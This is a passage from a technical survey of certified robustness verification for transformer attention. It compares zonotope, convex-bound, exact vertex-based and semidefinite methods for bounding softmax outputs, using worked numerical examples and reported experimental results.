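The upper bound on the first weight no longer exceeds 1, because the denominator is 1 plus positive terms. Most of this improvement comes from the formula rather than the zonotope. Linear relaxation applied to the same differences gives $[0.535, 0.997]$ at $r = 0.5$, which is slightly tighter than the zonotope's interval because its bounding lines don't have to be parallel.

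Using differences loosens the bound on the third weight. The first score exceeds the third by between 1 and 3, so the exponential of that difference ranges from 2.7 to 20. A straight line that stays below this steep curve without becoming negative has to drop almost to zero at the left end. The denominator is actually at least 4.09, but its computed lower bound is 1.08, so the computed upper bound on the weight is 0.923.

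In DeepT's subtraction step, shared symbols carry dependencies among the softmax inputs. DeepT then approximates each exponential from the range of one difference, regardless of the others. In their *GaLileo* paper, Zhang and colleagues object that DeepT, like the first verifier, neglects the dependencies among the softmax inputs, but this is fair only for the steps after subtraction.

### Making the weights sum to one

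After these approximations, the zonotope may contain weights whose sum isn't 1. DeepT adds the constraint back. Suppose a head reads two positions and the analysis has found

$$a_1 = 0.6 + 0.1\varepsilon + 0.05\eta_1, \qquad a_2 = 0.4 - 0.1\varepsilon + 0.05\eta_2 .$$

Their sum is $1 + 0.05(\eta_1 + \eta_2)$, so $\eta_2$ must equal $-\eta_1$, and the analysis can substitute it. If the value vectors are the single numbers 11 and 10, the output before the substitution is

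$$11a_1 + 10a_2 = 10.6 + 0.1\varepsilon + 0.55\eta_1 + 0.5\eta_2 ,$$

with range $[9.45, 11.75]$, which reaches beyond both values. Afterwards it is $10.6 + 0.1\varepsilon + 0.05\eta_1$, with range $[10.45, 10.75]$. The large common part of the two values no longer contributes to the error.

The constraint can also narrow the range of a symbol. If the computed sum were $1.02 + 0.05(\eta_1 + \eta_2)$, then $\eta_1 + \eta_2$ would have to be $-0.4$. Neither symbol could exceed 0.6, because the other can't go below $-1$. The analysis could then shrink both ranges from $[-1,1]$ to $[-1,0.6]$ wherever these symbols occur.

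### Keeping the number of symbols down

Every nonlinear operation adds symbols, and for every number in the network, the analysis stores a coefficient for each symbol the number depends on. Even if the analysis merges all the errors that affect only one attention weight into a single symbol, a head applied to a 32-word input adds 1,024 symbols, one for each pair of positions. The products with the value vectors and the feed-forward layers add more. Without some limit, memory and the time for each dot product would grow with every layer.

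DeepT therefore reduces the number of symbols as it goes. It keeps a fixed number of the ordinary symbols, choosing those whose coefficients have the largest total size. For each coordinate, it adds up the absolute coefficients of the remaining symbols and uses the sum as the coefficient of one new symbol used only in that coordinate.

The range of each coordinate stays the same, but relations between coordinates are lost. Let $x$ and $y$ both equal $0.3\eta_1 + 0.1\eta_2$, so that $x - y = 0$. If the analysis replaces $\eta_2$ with a separate new symbol in each coordinate, then $x = 0.3\eta_1 + 0.1\xi_1$ and $y = 0.3\eta_1 + 0.1\xi_2$. The larger term, $0.3\eta_1$, still cancels, but $x - y$ can now be anything in $[-0.2, 0.2]$. A lower limit on the number of symbols therefore saves memory but brings the zonotope closer to an interval analysis.

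There is some evidence from other networks that the loss can be small. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) verified networks that classify points in a plane and have 200 tanh neurons in each hidden layer. Every layer added about 200 new symbols. Limiting the total to 128 reduced the share of the plane they could certify by at most 1.3 percentage points, because the dropped symbols had tiny coefficients. These classifiers had two inputs and no attention, so the loss in a transformer could be quite different.

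### What DeepT achieved in 2021

Bonaert and colleagues reported that DeepT's average certified radii were 28 times larger than the state of the art at the time. Zhang and colleagues later compared DeepT with the mixed forward and backward linear relaxation of Shi and colleagues, and described DeepT as more precise but slower. DeepT's forward pass retains cancellations that the forward part of Shi and colleagues' method loses inside attention, which probably explains some of the difference in precision.

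A factor like 28 is hard to interpret without the radii. The baseline loses precision with every layer, so in a deep network a method that loses slightly less per layer can achieve a radius many times larger, even though both radii are small. In the *GaLileo* experiments on SST, for example, the baseline's radius was about 90 times smaller with twelve layers than with three, so 28 times the twelve-layer radius would still be less than a third of the three-layer radius.

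Like Shi and colleagues' networks, DeepT's left out the division by the standard deviation in layer normalization. The results therefore don't show how DeepT would perform on a transformer with standard normalization, for which linear relaxation had certified only tiny radii.

The second set of results concerned synonym attacks, the word substitutions that Jia and colleagues had studied with intervals. If 15 words have one synonym each, enumeration requires running the network on $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ variants. DeepT can instead pass one region per word through the network, as the interval method does with boxes.

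Bonaert and colleagues presented this as the first certification of transformers against such attacks on long sequences. They reported a high success rate on sequences for which enumeration would take 100 to 1,000 times as long as their method. Enumeration would therefore have been slow but possible for these sequences, while it would be hopeless for most of the film reviews that Jia and colleagues used.

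### Polynomials in the same symbols

A zonotope has to turn $4 - e^2$ into a centre and a new symbol, losing the product's dependence on $e$. A polynomial zonotope can keep $e^2$ as a term. Sums and products of such expressions are exact, so only non-polynomial functions, such as exponentials, need an approximation. The analysis replaces each of these with a polynomial plus an interval that provably contains the error.

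Xie and Alanwar compared two ways to choose the polynomial. A Taylor polynomial matches the function closely near one point, while a Chebyshev polynomial keeps the worst error over the range small. The difference is large for wide ranges. On $[-4,4]$, the maximum Taylor error for the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is 0.82 at degree 4 and 2.1 at degree 8, although the function's values lie between 0 and 1. The Chebyshev errors at the same degrees are 0.031 and 0.0018. The Taylor series of $\sigma$ around 0 converges only up to a distance of $\pi$, so adding terms increases the error beyond that distance.

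For the softmax, they also begin with score differences, but they avoid the reciprocal of a sum. For three scores, let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the two competing scores minus the score of key $i$. Then

$$a_i = \sigma(-L_i), \qquad L_i = d_1 + \log\bigl(1 + e^{\,d_2 - d_1}\bigr) .$$

The logarithm and the sigmoid each take a single input, and neither requires division by a number that might be zero. The logarithmic step would have to be repeated for each additional competing key.

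DeepT's softmax rule takes a zonotope of scores and returns a zonotope that contains every combination of weights those scores can produce. This is a counterexample to Xie and Alanwar's statement that the literature has no sound set-level treatment of softmax. In their abstract, they make the narrower claim that theirs is, to their knowledge, the first polynomial treatment and that the existing sound ones are linear relaxations, which DeepT doesn't contradict.

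They also argue that building the softmax from exponentials and a reciprocal fails for wide ranges of scores, because the computed lower bound of the denominator falls below zero. Straight-line bounds can avoid this by using a tangent that stays positive, but this can lose a lot of precision, as the third weight in the table shows. The logarithmic form is much more precise for that weight, even without higher-degree polynomials. With parallel lines for both functions, it gives $[0.001, 0.245]$ for the third weight at $r = 0.5$, so the upper bound falls from 0.923 to almost exactly the true value. For the first weight it gives $[0.547, 0.958]$.

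In Xie and Alanwar's own test, higher degrees contributed little. They took the scores 1.5, 0 and $-1$, let each vary independently, and asked how far the scores could move before the first weight might no longer be the largest. The true answer is 0.75, half the distance between the top two scores.

| Method | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.456 |
| Taylor, degree 1 | 0.576 |
| Taylor, degree 8 | 0.612 |
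| Chebyshev, degree 1 | 0.614 |
| Chebyshev, degree 2 | 0.654 |
| Chebyshev, degree 4 | 0.622 |
| Chebyshev, degree 8 | 0.613 |

The Chebyshev result at degree 8 is no better than at degree 1. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to a separate limit on degree. After each step, the analysis cuts the polynomials in the shared symbols back to a total degree of 3, and the discarded terms become error. On a trained classifier with three classes, they measured the largest radius of uncertainty in the scores at which the analysis could still prove that the winning probability was above one half. This radius was on average 1.23 times as large with Chebyshev polynomials as with Taylor polynomials of the same degree. In both tests the softmax produced the final class probabilities, so the tests provide no direct evidence about attention.

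Their experiment with handwritten digits shows when shared symbols help most. One symbol changed the brightness of all 784 pixels together by up to 0.30, and another changed their contrast by up to 30%. The classifier had six hidden layers of tanh neurons. Interval arithmetic, which treats the pixels as independent, certified none of the 60 test images at any positive fraction of the combined range. When only the contrast varied, Chebyshev polynomials of degree 4 certified the full range for 58 images and Taylor polynomials for 52.

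The number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of symbols, however. A polynomial of total degree 4 in two symbols has 15 coefficients. With a separate symbol for each of 784 pixels, it would have about 16 billion, unless most of them were zero. The same difficulty arises for a perturbed token in GPT-2 small, which has 768 coordinates. An ordinary zonotope needs only a centre and 768 coefficients for each number that depends on that token alone, plus more coefficients for approximation errors.

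## The tightest bound that score intervals allow

Zonotopes gain precision by recording which scores vary together. Many verifiers have discarded this information by the time they reach the softmax. For each row of attention they know only a score box and a fixed coefficient $c_j$ for each key, which measures how much attention to that key adds to the quantity they want to bound. If that quantity is the output of a head with fixed one-dimensional value vectors, the coefficients are those values. If it is the margin between two classes, the verifier obtains the coefficients from bounds on the later layers. It then needs a lower bound on

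$$\min_{s \,\in\, \text{score box}} \ \sum_j c_j\, a_j(s).$$

In the earlier example, three keys have scores 2, 0 and 0, each score can move up or down by at most $r = 0.5$, and the coefficients are 1, 0 and $-1$. Bounding the first and third weights separately gave a lower bound of 0.331. Researchers first tightened the bounds on individual weights and later solved the whole minimization exactly.

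### Convex bounds on each weight

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, replaced the linear bounds of earlier verifiers with curved ones. They looked for lower bounds that are convex in the scores and upper bounds that are concave, because convex optimization can handle both.

Earlier methods computed a weight by adding exponentials and taking a reciprocal. Wei and colleagues instead took the logarithm of the weight:

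$$\log a_1 = -\log \sum_j e^{\,s_j - s_1}, \qquad a_1 = e^{\log a_1}.$$

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials, known as log-sum-exp, is convex, so its negative is concave and can serve as part of an upper bound without any approximation. Only the final exponential needs one. The score box gives the weight's lowest and highest values, $a_1^{\text{lo}}$ and $a_1^{\text{hi}}$, and the line through the exponential's two ends lies above it. The resulting upper bound is a mixture of the two extreme values:

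$$a_1 \le w\, a_1^{\text{hi}} + (1-w)\, a_1^{\text{lo}}, \qquad w = \frac{\log a_1 - \log a_1^{\text{lo}}}{\log a_1^{\text{hi}} - \log a_1^{\text{lo}}} .$$

Keeping the curves in the older exponential-reciprocal form gives an upper bound that mixes the same two values but with a larger share of the higher one, so the log-sum-exp upper bound is always at least as tight. For two keys, the log-sum-exp lower bound is also at least as tight, because it is the geometric mean of the two extreme weights, while the exponential-reciprocal lower bound is their harmonic mean, which is never larger than the geometric mean.

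Suppose there are two keys and the difference between their scores can be anything from $-2$ to 2. The first weight then lies between 0.119 and 0.881. At the midpoint, where the scores are equal and the true weight is 0.5, the bounds are:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier linear bounds | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Exponential-reciprocal, curved | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.324 | 0.665 |

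The linear upper bound exceeds 0.881, so here it is looser than a constant bound. This was common in Wei and colleagues' tests on random softmax inputs. With 16 keys, scores that could move by 1 in either direction, and a key that usually received little weight, the linear upper bound had on average at least ten times as much slack as the constant bound. The log-sum-exp upper bound had about half the slack of the curved exponential-reciprocal bound.

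With more than two keys, the lower bound needs a further approximation inside the logarithm. Wei and colleagues gave two versions. One works with the scores directly, and the other first subtracts from every score the score of the key whose interval has the highest midpoint. The direct version was better when no key dominated, and subtraction helped when one key had more than about 90% of the weight. Neither version is provably tighter than the exponential-reciprocal lower bound, and the direct version was looser in a minority of the random tests.

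Using the curves themselves requires a convex solver, and the products of queries and keys are hard to include in a convex problem. Wei and colleagues therefore used tangent planes for attention. A tangent plane to a convex function never rises above it, so it is a sound linear lower bound that fits into ordinary linear relaxation. The tangent plane approximates the composed curve only once, while the earlier method makes a separate linear approximation at each step of the softmax.

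They tested this on three networks trained to recognize the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, using the first 500 test images and letting every pixel change by 4 to 6 levels out of 256. The percentages count all 500 images, including those that a network misclassifies:

| Network | Pixel change | Earlier linear bounds | Log-sum-exp, with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4/256 | 74.0% | 84.0% |
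| Small | 6/256 | 61.2% | 76.4% |
| Medium | 4/256 | 60.0% | 84.6% |
| Medium | 6/256 | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Large | 4/256 | 42.0% | 70.8% |
| Large | 6/256 | 1.6% | 11.6% |

The gains were much smaller on film reviews from SST-2, a version of the sentiment data used in earlier transformer experiments. When each embedding coordinate could move by 0.02, every method certified 68.8% of reviews. At 0.16, the linear bounds certified 26.4%, and the direct version of the log-sum-exp bound certified 28.2%.

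These networks were an easy test for a softmax bound. They compressed the whole image or review into a single vector, split that vector into two or four pieces, and applied attention to the pieces. The SST-2 model had only two positions to attend to, however long the review was. The networks had also been trained on adversarially perturbed inputs, which tends to make networks more robust.

### Pushing each score to an end

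Wei and colleagues bound each weight separately, without using the coefficients. In the three-key example, the verifier can minimize the convex lower bound on the first weight minus the concave upper bound on the third. This gives 0.348, about halfway between the interval result and the exact minimum.

In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi computed the exact minimum. They replaced each score by its exponential $y_j = e^{s_j}$, which lies between $L_j = e^{s_j^{\text{lo}}}$ and $U_j = e^{s_j^{\text{hi}}}$. The objective becomes a ratio of two linear functions:

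$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_j c_j y_j}{\sum_j y_j}.$$

Now hold every $y_j$ fixed except $y_i$. Let $D$ be the sum of the others, and let $A$ be their sum after multiplying each by its coefficient. Then

$$R = \frac{c_i y_i + A}{y_i + D}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dy_i} = \frac{c_i D - A}{(y_i + D)^2}.$$

The numerator of the derivative doesn't contain $y_i$, so its sign can't change as $y_i$ moves through its interval. The ratio therefore rises throughout, falls throughout or stays constant. Starting from any minimum, one can move the scores one at a time to an end of their intervals without increasing the output, so some corner of the score box attains the minimum.

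With $K$ keys there are $2^K$ corners, which is 65,536 for 16 keys and more than $10^{38}$ for 128, but we can use the coefficients to decide which ones to check. Ataei's argument uses the derivative of the output with respect to a score, which is $a_j$ times the difference between $c_j$ and the output. Raising a score therefore moves the output toward that key's coefficient. At the minimum, every key whose coefficient is below the output must have its score at the upper end of its interval, and every key whose coefficient is above the output must have its score at the lower end, because otherwise moving that score would lower the output further. If a coefficient equals the output, its score has no effect.

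We don't know the minimum in advance, but once the coefficients are in ascending order, it can fall in only $K + 1$ places among them. Each place corresponds to one corner, where the first $m$ keys have their scores at the upper end and the rest at the lower end:

$$\tau_m = \frac{U_1 c_1 + \dots + U_m c_m + L_{m+1} c_{m+1} + \dots + L_K c_K}{U_1 + \dots + U_m + L_{m+1} + \dots + L_K}, \qquad 0 \le m \le K.$$

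The smallest $\tau_m$ is the exact minimum. Running totals from both ends of the list give all the sums, so most of the computation is sorting, which takes time proportional to $K \log K$. In tests with up to 16 keys, the result matched a search of all corners to within $5 \times 10^{-7}$. With 16 keys, this method took 0.0004 seconds and the full search took 0.11 seconds.

In the three-key example, the ascending order is third key, second key, first key. The four candidates are:

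| Scores at the upper end | Scores of keys 1, 2 and 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.680 |
| Third | 1.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.421 |
| Third and second | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.364 |
| All | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.680 |

The exact lower bound is therefore 0.364. The first and last candidates equal the unperturbed output because all three scores move by the same amount in each. At the minimum, the coefficients 0 and $-1$ lie below 0.364 and the coefficient 1 lies above it, as they must by the derivative argument.

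To get the upper bound, the verifier reverses the signs of the coefficients and runs the same procedure. The upper bound is 0.864, compared with 0.867 from separate weights. At $r = 1$, the exact lower bound is 0, whereas separate weights gave $-0.135$, so a verifier that has to prove the output is never negative no longer raises a false alarm. If the values are 11, 10 and 9, the lower bound at $r = 0.5$ is 10.364, because adding 10 to every coefficient adds 10 to every candidate.

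The sorting rule was used in fuzzy set theory before it was applied to attention. In that theory, elements belong to a set to some degree, and an analyst may know only an interval for each degree. Finding the lowest possible average of the elements, weighted by these degrees, is the same problem as minimizing $R$. *Type-2 fuzzy reliability redundancy allocation problem and its solution* (2020) describes a procedure that sorts the elements, guesses where to switch from upper to lower ends, and moves the switch point until it agrees with the resulting average. *A multi-objective reliability-redundancy allocation problem with active redundancy* (2020) credits Karnik and Mendel (2001) with the calculation of these switch points. In the three-key example, the procedure first raises only the third score and gets 0.421. This is above the second key's coefficient, so the procedure raises the second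 score too, gets 0.364 and stops.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi attribute the corner property to earlier work and present the reduction to $K + 1$ candidates as their own contribution. Because the fuzzy-set procedure predates their work, their new contribution seems to be applying the reduction to attention and building a verifier around it.

### What the score box leaves out

No sound method that uses only the coefficients and the score box can give a tighter lower bound. Suppose a method returned 0.37 for the three-key example. A head whose scores can take every combination in the box would produce 0.364 for one of its inputs, so the bound would be wrong for that head. The method receives the same coefficients and box for other heads too, so it can't safely return more than 0.364 for any of them. The same argument applies to every box and every set of coefficients.

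However, the box may contain combinations of scores that no input produces. In the earlier example with the scores $2 + t$, $t$ and $t$, the output is always 0.680, but the exact solver still returns 0.364 because the score box is the same. The worst corner has a first score of 1.5 and a third score of 0.5, and no single value of $t$ produces both.

Fixing the coefficients can also lose precision. When the value vectors vary, the verifier replaces each coefficient with its minimum. This is sound because attention weights are never negative, but like the interval rule, it ignores which score occurs with that minimum. The solver also handles each row separately. If the worst cases for two rows require different inputs, their sum is lower than any total the network can produce.

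### Tests on random problems

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi first compared the solver with Wei and colleagues' log-sum-exp bounds on random attention problems with 4 to 128 keys. They computed the score boxes with interval products, set the perturbation size to 0.02, and ran 600 trials for each number of keys. The certified rates cover all trials. The gap is the distance between the lower bound and the lowest margin an attack found, so the average slack can't be larger than the gap.

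| Keys | Certified, log-sum-exp | Certified, exact solver | Gap, log-sum-exp | Gap, exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.8% | 18.0% | 0.525 | 0.456 |
| 8 | 2.3% | 5.3% | 0.589 | 0.497 |
| 16 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.632 | 0.521 |
| 32 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.653 | 0.532 |
| 128 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.677 | 0.543 |

The optimality result guarantees that the exact solver gives the tighter bound when both methods receive the same box and coefficients, so the experiment only measures how much tighter it is. The exact solver reduced the gap by 13% with 4 keys and by 20% with 128. The rest of the gap comes from the box, the coefficients or the attack's failure to find the worst input, and it is large enough that neither method certified anything with 32 or more keys.

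They also wrote their own version of the softmax bound from Zhang and colleagues' GaLileo, whose code is not public. It certified 16.5%, 3.7% and 0.2% of the trials with 4, 8 and 16 keys. These rates are closer to the exact solver's than the log-sum-exp bounds' rates are. The trials with 16 keys took 19 seconds with this version and 0.03 seconds with the exact solver.

### Tests on image models

For trained models, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built a verifier called Vertex-CROWN. It uses the linear relaxation method CROWN to bound the scores and coefficients, then applies the exact solver to each row. The first models cut MNIST images into 16 or 49 patches, treated each patch as a token, and applied a linear classifier after attention. Every pixel could change by up to $\epsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 1. These rates count only images that the model classifies correctly:

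| Task and tokens | $\epsilon$ | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.02 | 84.0% | 97.2% |
| 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

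The large gains were in distinguishing zeros from ones, a task on which the models were over 99% accurate. On all ten digits, accuracy was 87.5%, and at $\epsilon = 0.03$ even Vertex-CROWN certified almost nothing. The results also come from few training runs, three for the 16-token models and two for the 49-token model. Resampling the three runs behind the rise from 20.3% to 77.8% gave improvements between 39 and 67 percentage points.

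CROWN probably fails at larger perturbations because its linear relaxation can bound an attention row's contribution below the row's smallest coefficient. The exact bound can never fall that low, since the contribution is a weighted average of the coefficients. In the three-key example, the relaxation allowed a single attention weight of 2.22. For the 16-token zero-or-one model at $\epsilon = 0.05$, CROWN's average lower bound on the margin was $-74.5$, compared with $-2.1$ for Vertex-CROWN. Any method that kept the bound at or above the smallest coefficient would recover part of this difference. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi did not run Wei and colleagues' bounds on the image models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required an exact solution.

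The next models were complete transformer blocks, in which a residual connection and a feed-forward layer follow attention. The verifier needs a linear bound on the feed-forward layer before it can compute the coefficients, and this bound adds its own slack. For each rival class, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi therefore ran both CROWN and Vertex-CROWN and kept the higher lower bound. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and on grey versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the rates count misclassified images as uncertified:

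| Data and model | Accuracy | $\epsilon$ | CROWN | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, hidden size 32 | 70.8% | 0.01 | 45.6% | 48.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, hidden size 32 | 70.8% | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, hidden size 32 | 70.8% | 0.03 | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, hidden size 16 | 67.2% | 0.02 | 9.6% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-10, hidden size 32 | 34.6% | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

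One has to divide these figures by the model's accuracy to compare them with the MNIST table. The 14.0% at $\epsilon = 0.02$ then becomes about 20% of the images that the model classifies correctly.

The exact solver matters more as the score boxes grow. On Fashion-MNIST with hidden size 32, it improved the bound for 31% of the correctly classified images at $\epsilon = 0.01$ and for 99.7% at 0.02. At 0.01, CROWN's bound was usually at least as good, because CROWN keeps track of dependencies on the input through the softmax and a score box discards them.

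### Slope optimization and branch-and-bound

CROWN with its standard slopes is a weak opponent, so Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also ran α-CROWN, which optimizes the slopes, and a branch-and-bound verifier with a limit of 600 seconds per case. They did this on selected small attention blocks:

| Block and $\epsilon$ | CROWN | α-CROWN | Branch-and-bound | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 keys, hidden size 16, 0.05 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
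| 4 keys, hidden size 32, 0.03 | 8.3% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| Trained residual block, 0.03 | 31.3% | 41.0% | not run | 33.7% |
| Trained residual block, 0.05 | 0.0% | 6.7% | not run | 16.3% |

The percentages in the first two rows come from only 24 synthetic trials each, so 62.5% against 50.0% is a difference of three trials. α-CROWN and Vertex-CROWN practically tied in two further settings at $\epsilon = 0.03$, with 4 and 6 keys. The rates for the residual block count only correctly classified inputs. On this block, α-CROWN was ahead at the smaller perturbation and behind at the larger one, which fits the pattern in the image tests.

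Vertex-CROWN's speed advantage is clearer. It took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per trial, α-CROWN took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds, and branch-and-bound took 268 to 395 seconds on average. Every case that branch-and-bound failed to certify ended without an answer or with an error, so a longer time limit might have raised its certification rates.

The speed advantage disappears on complete blocks. For an MNIST model with hidden size 32, CROWN alone took 0.11 seconds per image and the combination took 1.13 seconds. Nearly all the extra time went into computing the score intervals and coefficients, while sorting and checking the candidates took about 0.0002 seconds.

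### The slack that remains

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured the other sources of slack on instances small enough to search with a fine grid of inputs. For a single row of attention, the lower bound was still 0.205 too low on average after they solved the softmax problem exactly. The score box accounted for 0.048 of this, and bounding the values separately from the scores for the other 0.157. With two rows and a residual connection, the average error was 0.379, of which 0.228 came from the score boxes and 0.151 from combining worst cases from different inputs. In a third test, relaxing a ReLU layer after attention loosened the bound by 0.625.

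The models were also small, with a single block and no layer normalization, so these proportions may not hold for a deep transformer. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the experiments used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors could turn a slightly negative bound into a positive one. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi supply a slower version of the solver that rounds in the safe direction. For Fashion-MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.02$, they also checked that no positive bound was below 0.0001, so rounding is unlikely to have produced a false certificate there.

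## Bounding where a head attends together with what it reads

Changing a token alters both its score and its value vector, so a change that attracts more attention to a position may also lower what the head reads there. In the small searches for *Vertex-Softmax*, ignoring this connection caused about three quarters of the slack that remained in a single row of attention after solving the softmax problem exactly. Ataei's preprint on conic certification builds the connection into the bound and shows which versions of the problem an efficient algorithm can solve exactly, and how fast the slack shrinks as the perturbation does.

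Ataei measures a head's output along one fixed direction. Each key then contributes a number $h_j$, the component of its value vector in that direction, and the output is $\sum_j a_j h_j$. Below, a key's value means $h_j$.

### Fixed queries and word lists

Sorting the keys gives the exact worst case for a score box with fixed values. There is also an exact method for a fixed query, which applies when the token at the reading position doesn't change. Each score then depends on only one varying token. The output exceeds a threshold $\theta$ exactly when

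$$\sum_j e^{s_j}\,(h_j - \theta) > 0,$$

as one can see by writing the output as a ratio and multiplying by its denominator. Every term of this sum involves a single token, so the verifier can maximize the terms separately and add the results. The threshold at which the total reaches zero is the true maximum, and the maximizing tokens form an input that attains it. Dinkelbach published this way of maximizing ratios in 1967.

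One of Ataei's examples has two keys. The first key's token moves along a line, and its position $t$ lies between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. Its score is $t/2$ and its value is $1 - 2t$. The second key is the reading position itself, with a fixed score of 0 and a fixed value of 0. (In the preprint both values are 1 lower, which only lowers every output by 1.)

The output cannot exceed 0.6, because the sum is always negative at that threshold. The second key contributes $-0.6$, and the first contributes $e^{t/2}(0.4 - 2t)$, which is at most 0.571, at $t = -0.1$. At a threshold of 0.58, the second key contributes $-0.58$ and the first contributes up to 0.590, so the output can exceed 0.58. The largest possible sum is zero when the threshold is 0.585, so 0.585 is the true maximum. The output reaches it at $t = -0.1$, where the first key has its highest value, 1.2, and its lowest weight, 0.4875.

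If a token varies in a ball, its possible pairs of score and value fill an ellipse, and its largest contribution lies at one of at most five points on the ellipse's edge. For a head of GPT-2 small, the whole calculation took a median of 0.13 seconds.

The same method handles lists of substitute words, even if the query can change too. With 20 words and five candidates for each, there are about $10^{14}$ inputs, but the verifier solves only five problems with a fixed query, one for each candidate at the reading position. In a full network, this would cover only heads in the first layer. In later layers, the vectors at different positions no longer vary independently, because attention has mixed the words.

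### When the query varies too

If the query and a key both vary, the score contains products of their coordinates. Suppose the query has coordinates $u_1, u_2$ and the key $u'_1, u'_2$, each anywhere between $-1$ and 1, and the score is

$$u_1u'_1 + u_1u'_2 + u_2u'_1 - u_2u'_2 .$$

Each of the four terms can reach 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4. The true maximum is 2. The score is linear in each coordinate, so some maximum has every coordinate at $-1$ or 1. At such a point, the first three terms are all 1 only if all four coordinates have the same sign, and then the last term is $-1$.

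Finding the best combination of signs becomes very hard with many coordinates. Ataei proves this with a head that has two tokens and fixed values of 1 and 0, so its output is the weight on the first key, which is highest when the score is highest. The score can encode the maximum cut problem, which is the NP-hard task of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Bounding the head exactly is therefore NP-hard too.

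Approximation doesn't always help. Ataei considers such heads when the first score ranges over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can bound the maximum output of every such head to within 1/200 of the output's range. The proof uses Håstad's theorem that, under the same assumption, no efficient algorithm can always get within a factor better than 16/17 of the maximum cut. When the score can move this much, the attention weight responds strongly to it. A bound within 1/200 would therefore determine the highest score to within 3.8%, and so determine the maximum cut more accurately than is possible under Håstad's theorem.

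Both proofs depend on the corners of boxes. If two tokens vary in balls centred on zero and the values are fixed, the largest score is easy to compute. Ataei leaves open how hard the problem is for balls when there are more keys or the values vary too. The tests on GPT-2 small fall under this open case, so no known hardness result explains their slack.

### Pairing the best weight with the best value

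Ataei's faster bound sets every key's value to its maximum, then chooses the weights that maximise the weighted sum. The weights must sum to one, each must lie in the interval that the scores allow, and their total absolute change from the weights at the midpoint scores can be at most half the score width. The algorithm starts at the midpoint weights and moves weight from the keys with the lowest values to those with the highest until it reaches a limit. Given the score intervals, this takes 1.4 seconds for a million keys.

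In the two-key example, the first weight lies between 0.4875 and 0.5125, and the first value lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The algorithm multiplies the highest weight by the highest value and returns $0.5125 \cdot 1.2 = 0.615$. No input produces this pair, because the weight is highest at $t = 0.1$ and the value is highest at $t = -0.1$. The output actually varies between 0.410 and 0.585, so the bound is 0.030 too high.

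Reducing the perturbation tenfold leaves the bound almost as loose relative to the output's range. The excess falls to 0.00255 and the range to 0.0175, so the excess drops from 17% of the range to 15%. The excess stays above a seventh of the range however small the perturbation is.

Ataei calls such a bound first-order because its slack shrinks in proportion to the perturbation radius $\rho$. The slack of a second-order bound shrinks in proportion to $\rho^2$. Since the output's range is roughly proportional to $\rho$, the slack of a second-order bound becomes negligible relative to that range as $\rho$ goes to zero.

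The slack of the faster bound is at most the score width times half the spread between the highest and lowest possible values. In the example, this limits the slack to 0.06, twice its actual value. If some key has a large margin, the guarantee is much better because the slack shrinks exponentially with the margin.

A better choice of weights can't fix the bound. Suppose a second head's first token has two independent coordinates, one determining its score and the other its value. The token's score interval and value range could be the same as before, but this head's output could actually reach 0.615. A method that uses only these intervals can't distinguish the two heads, so it must return at least 0.615 for both. This also applies to the exact solution for a score box when each value is set to its maximum. A second-order bound needs information about which scores occur with which values.

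### A matrix of products

Ataei obtains this information by treating products of unknowns as separate variables. The idea comes from older work on quadratic optimization. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang applied it to ReLU networks in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018). They described $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ by the conditions $z \ge 0$, $z \ge x$ and $z(z - x) = 0$. If $z^2$ and $zx$ are separate variables, all three conditions are linear.

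New variables need some link to the quantities they stand for. In the earlier example with $q = 2 + e$ and $k = 2 - e$, where $e$ lies in $[-1,1]$, the product is $4 - e^2$. Let $m$ stand for $e$ and $Y$ for $e^2$, and arrange them in a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & m \\ m & Y \end{pmatrix}.$$

A real input satisfies $Y = m^2$, which describes a nonconvex curve. The relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, which here means $Y \ge m^2$, a convex region. Together with $Y \le 1$, this gives the exact range of $4 - Y$, $[3, 4]$.

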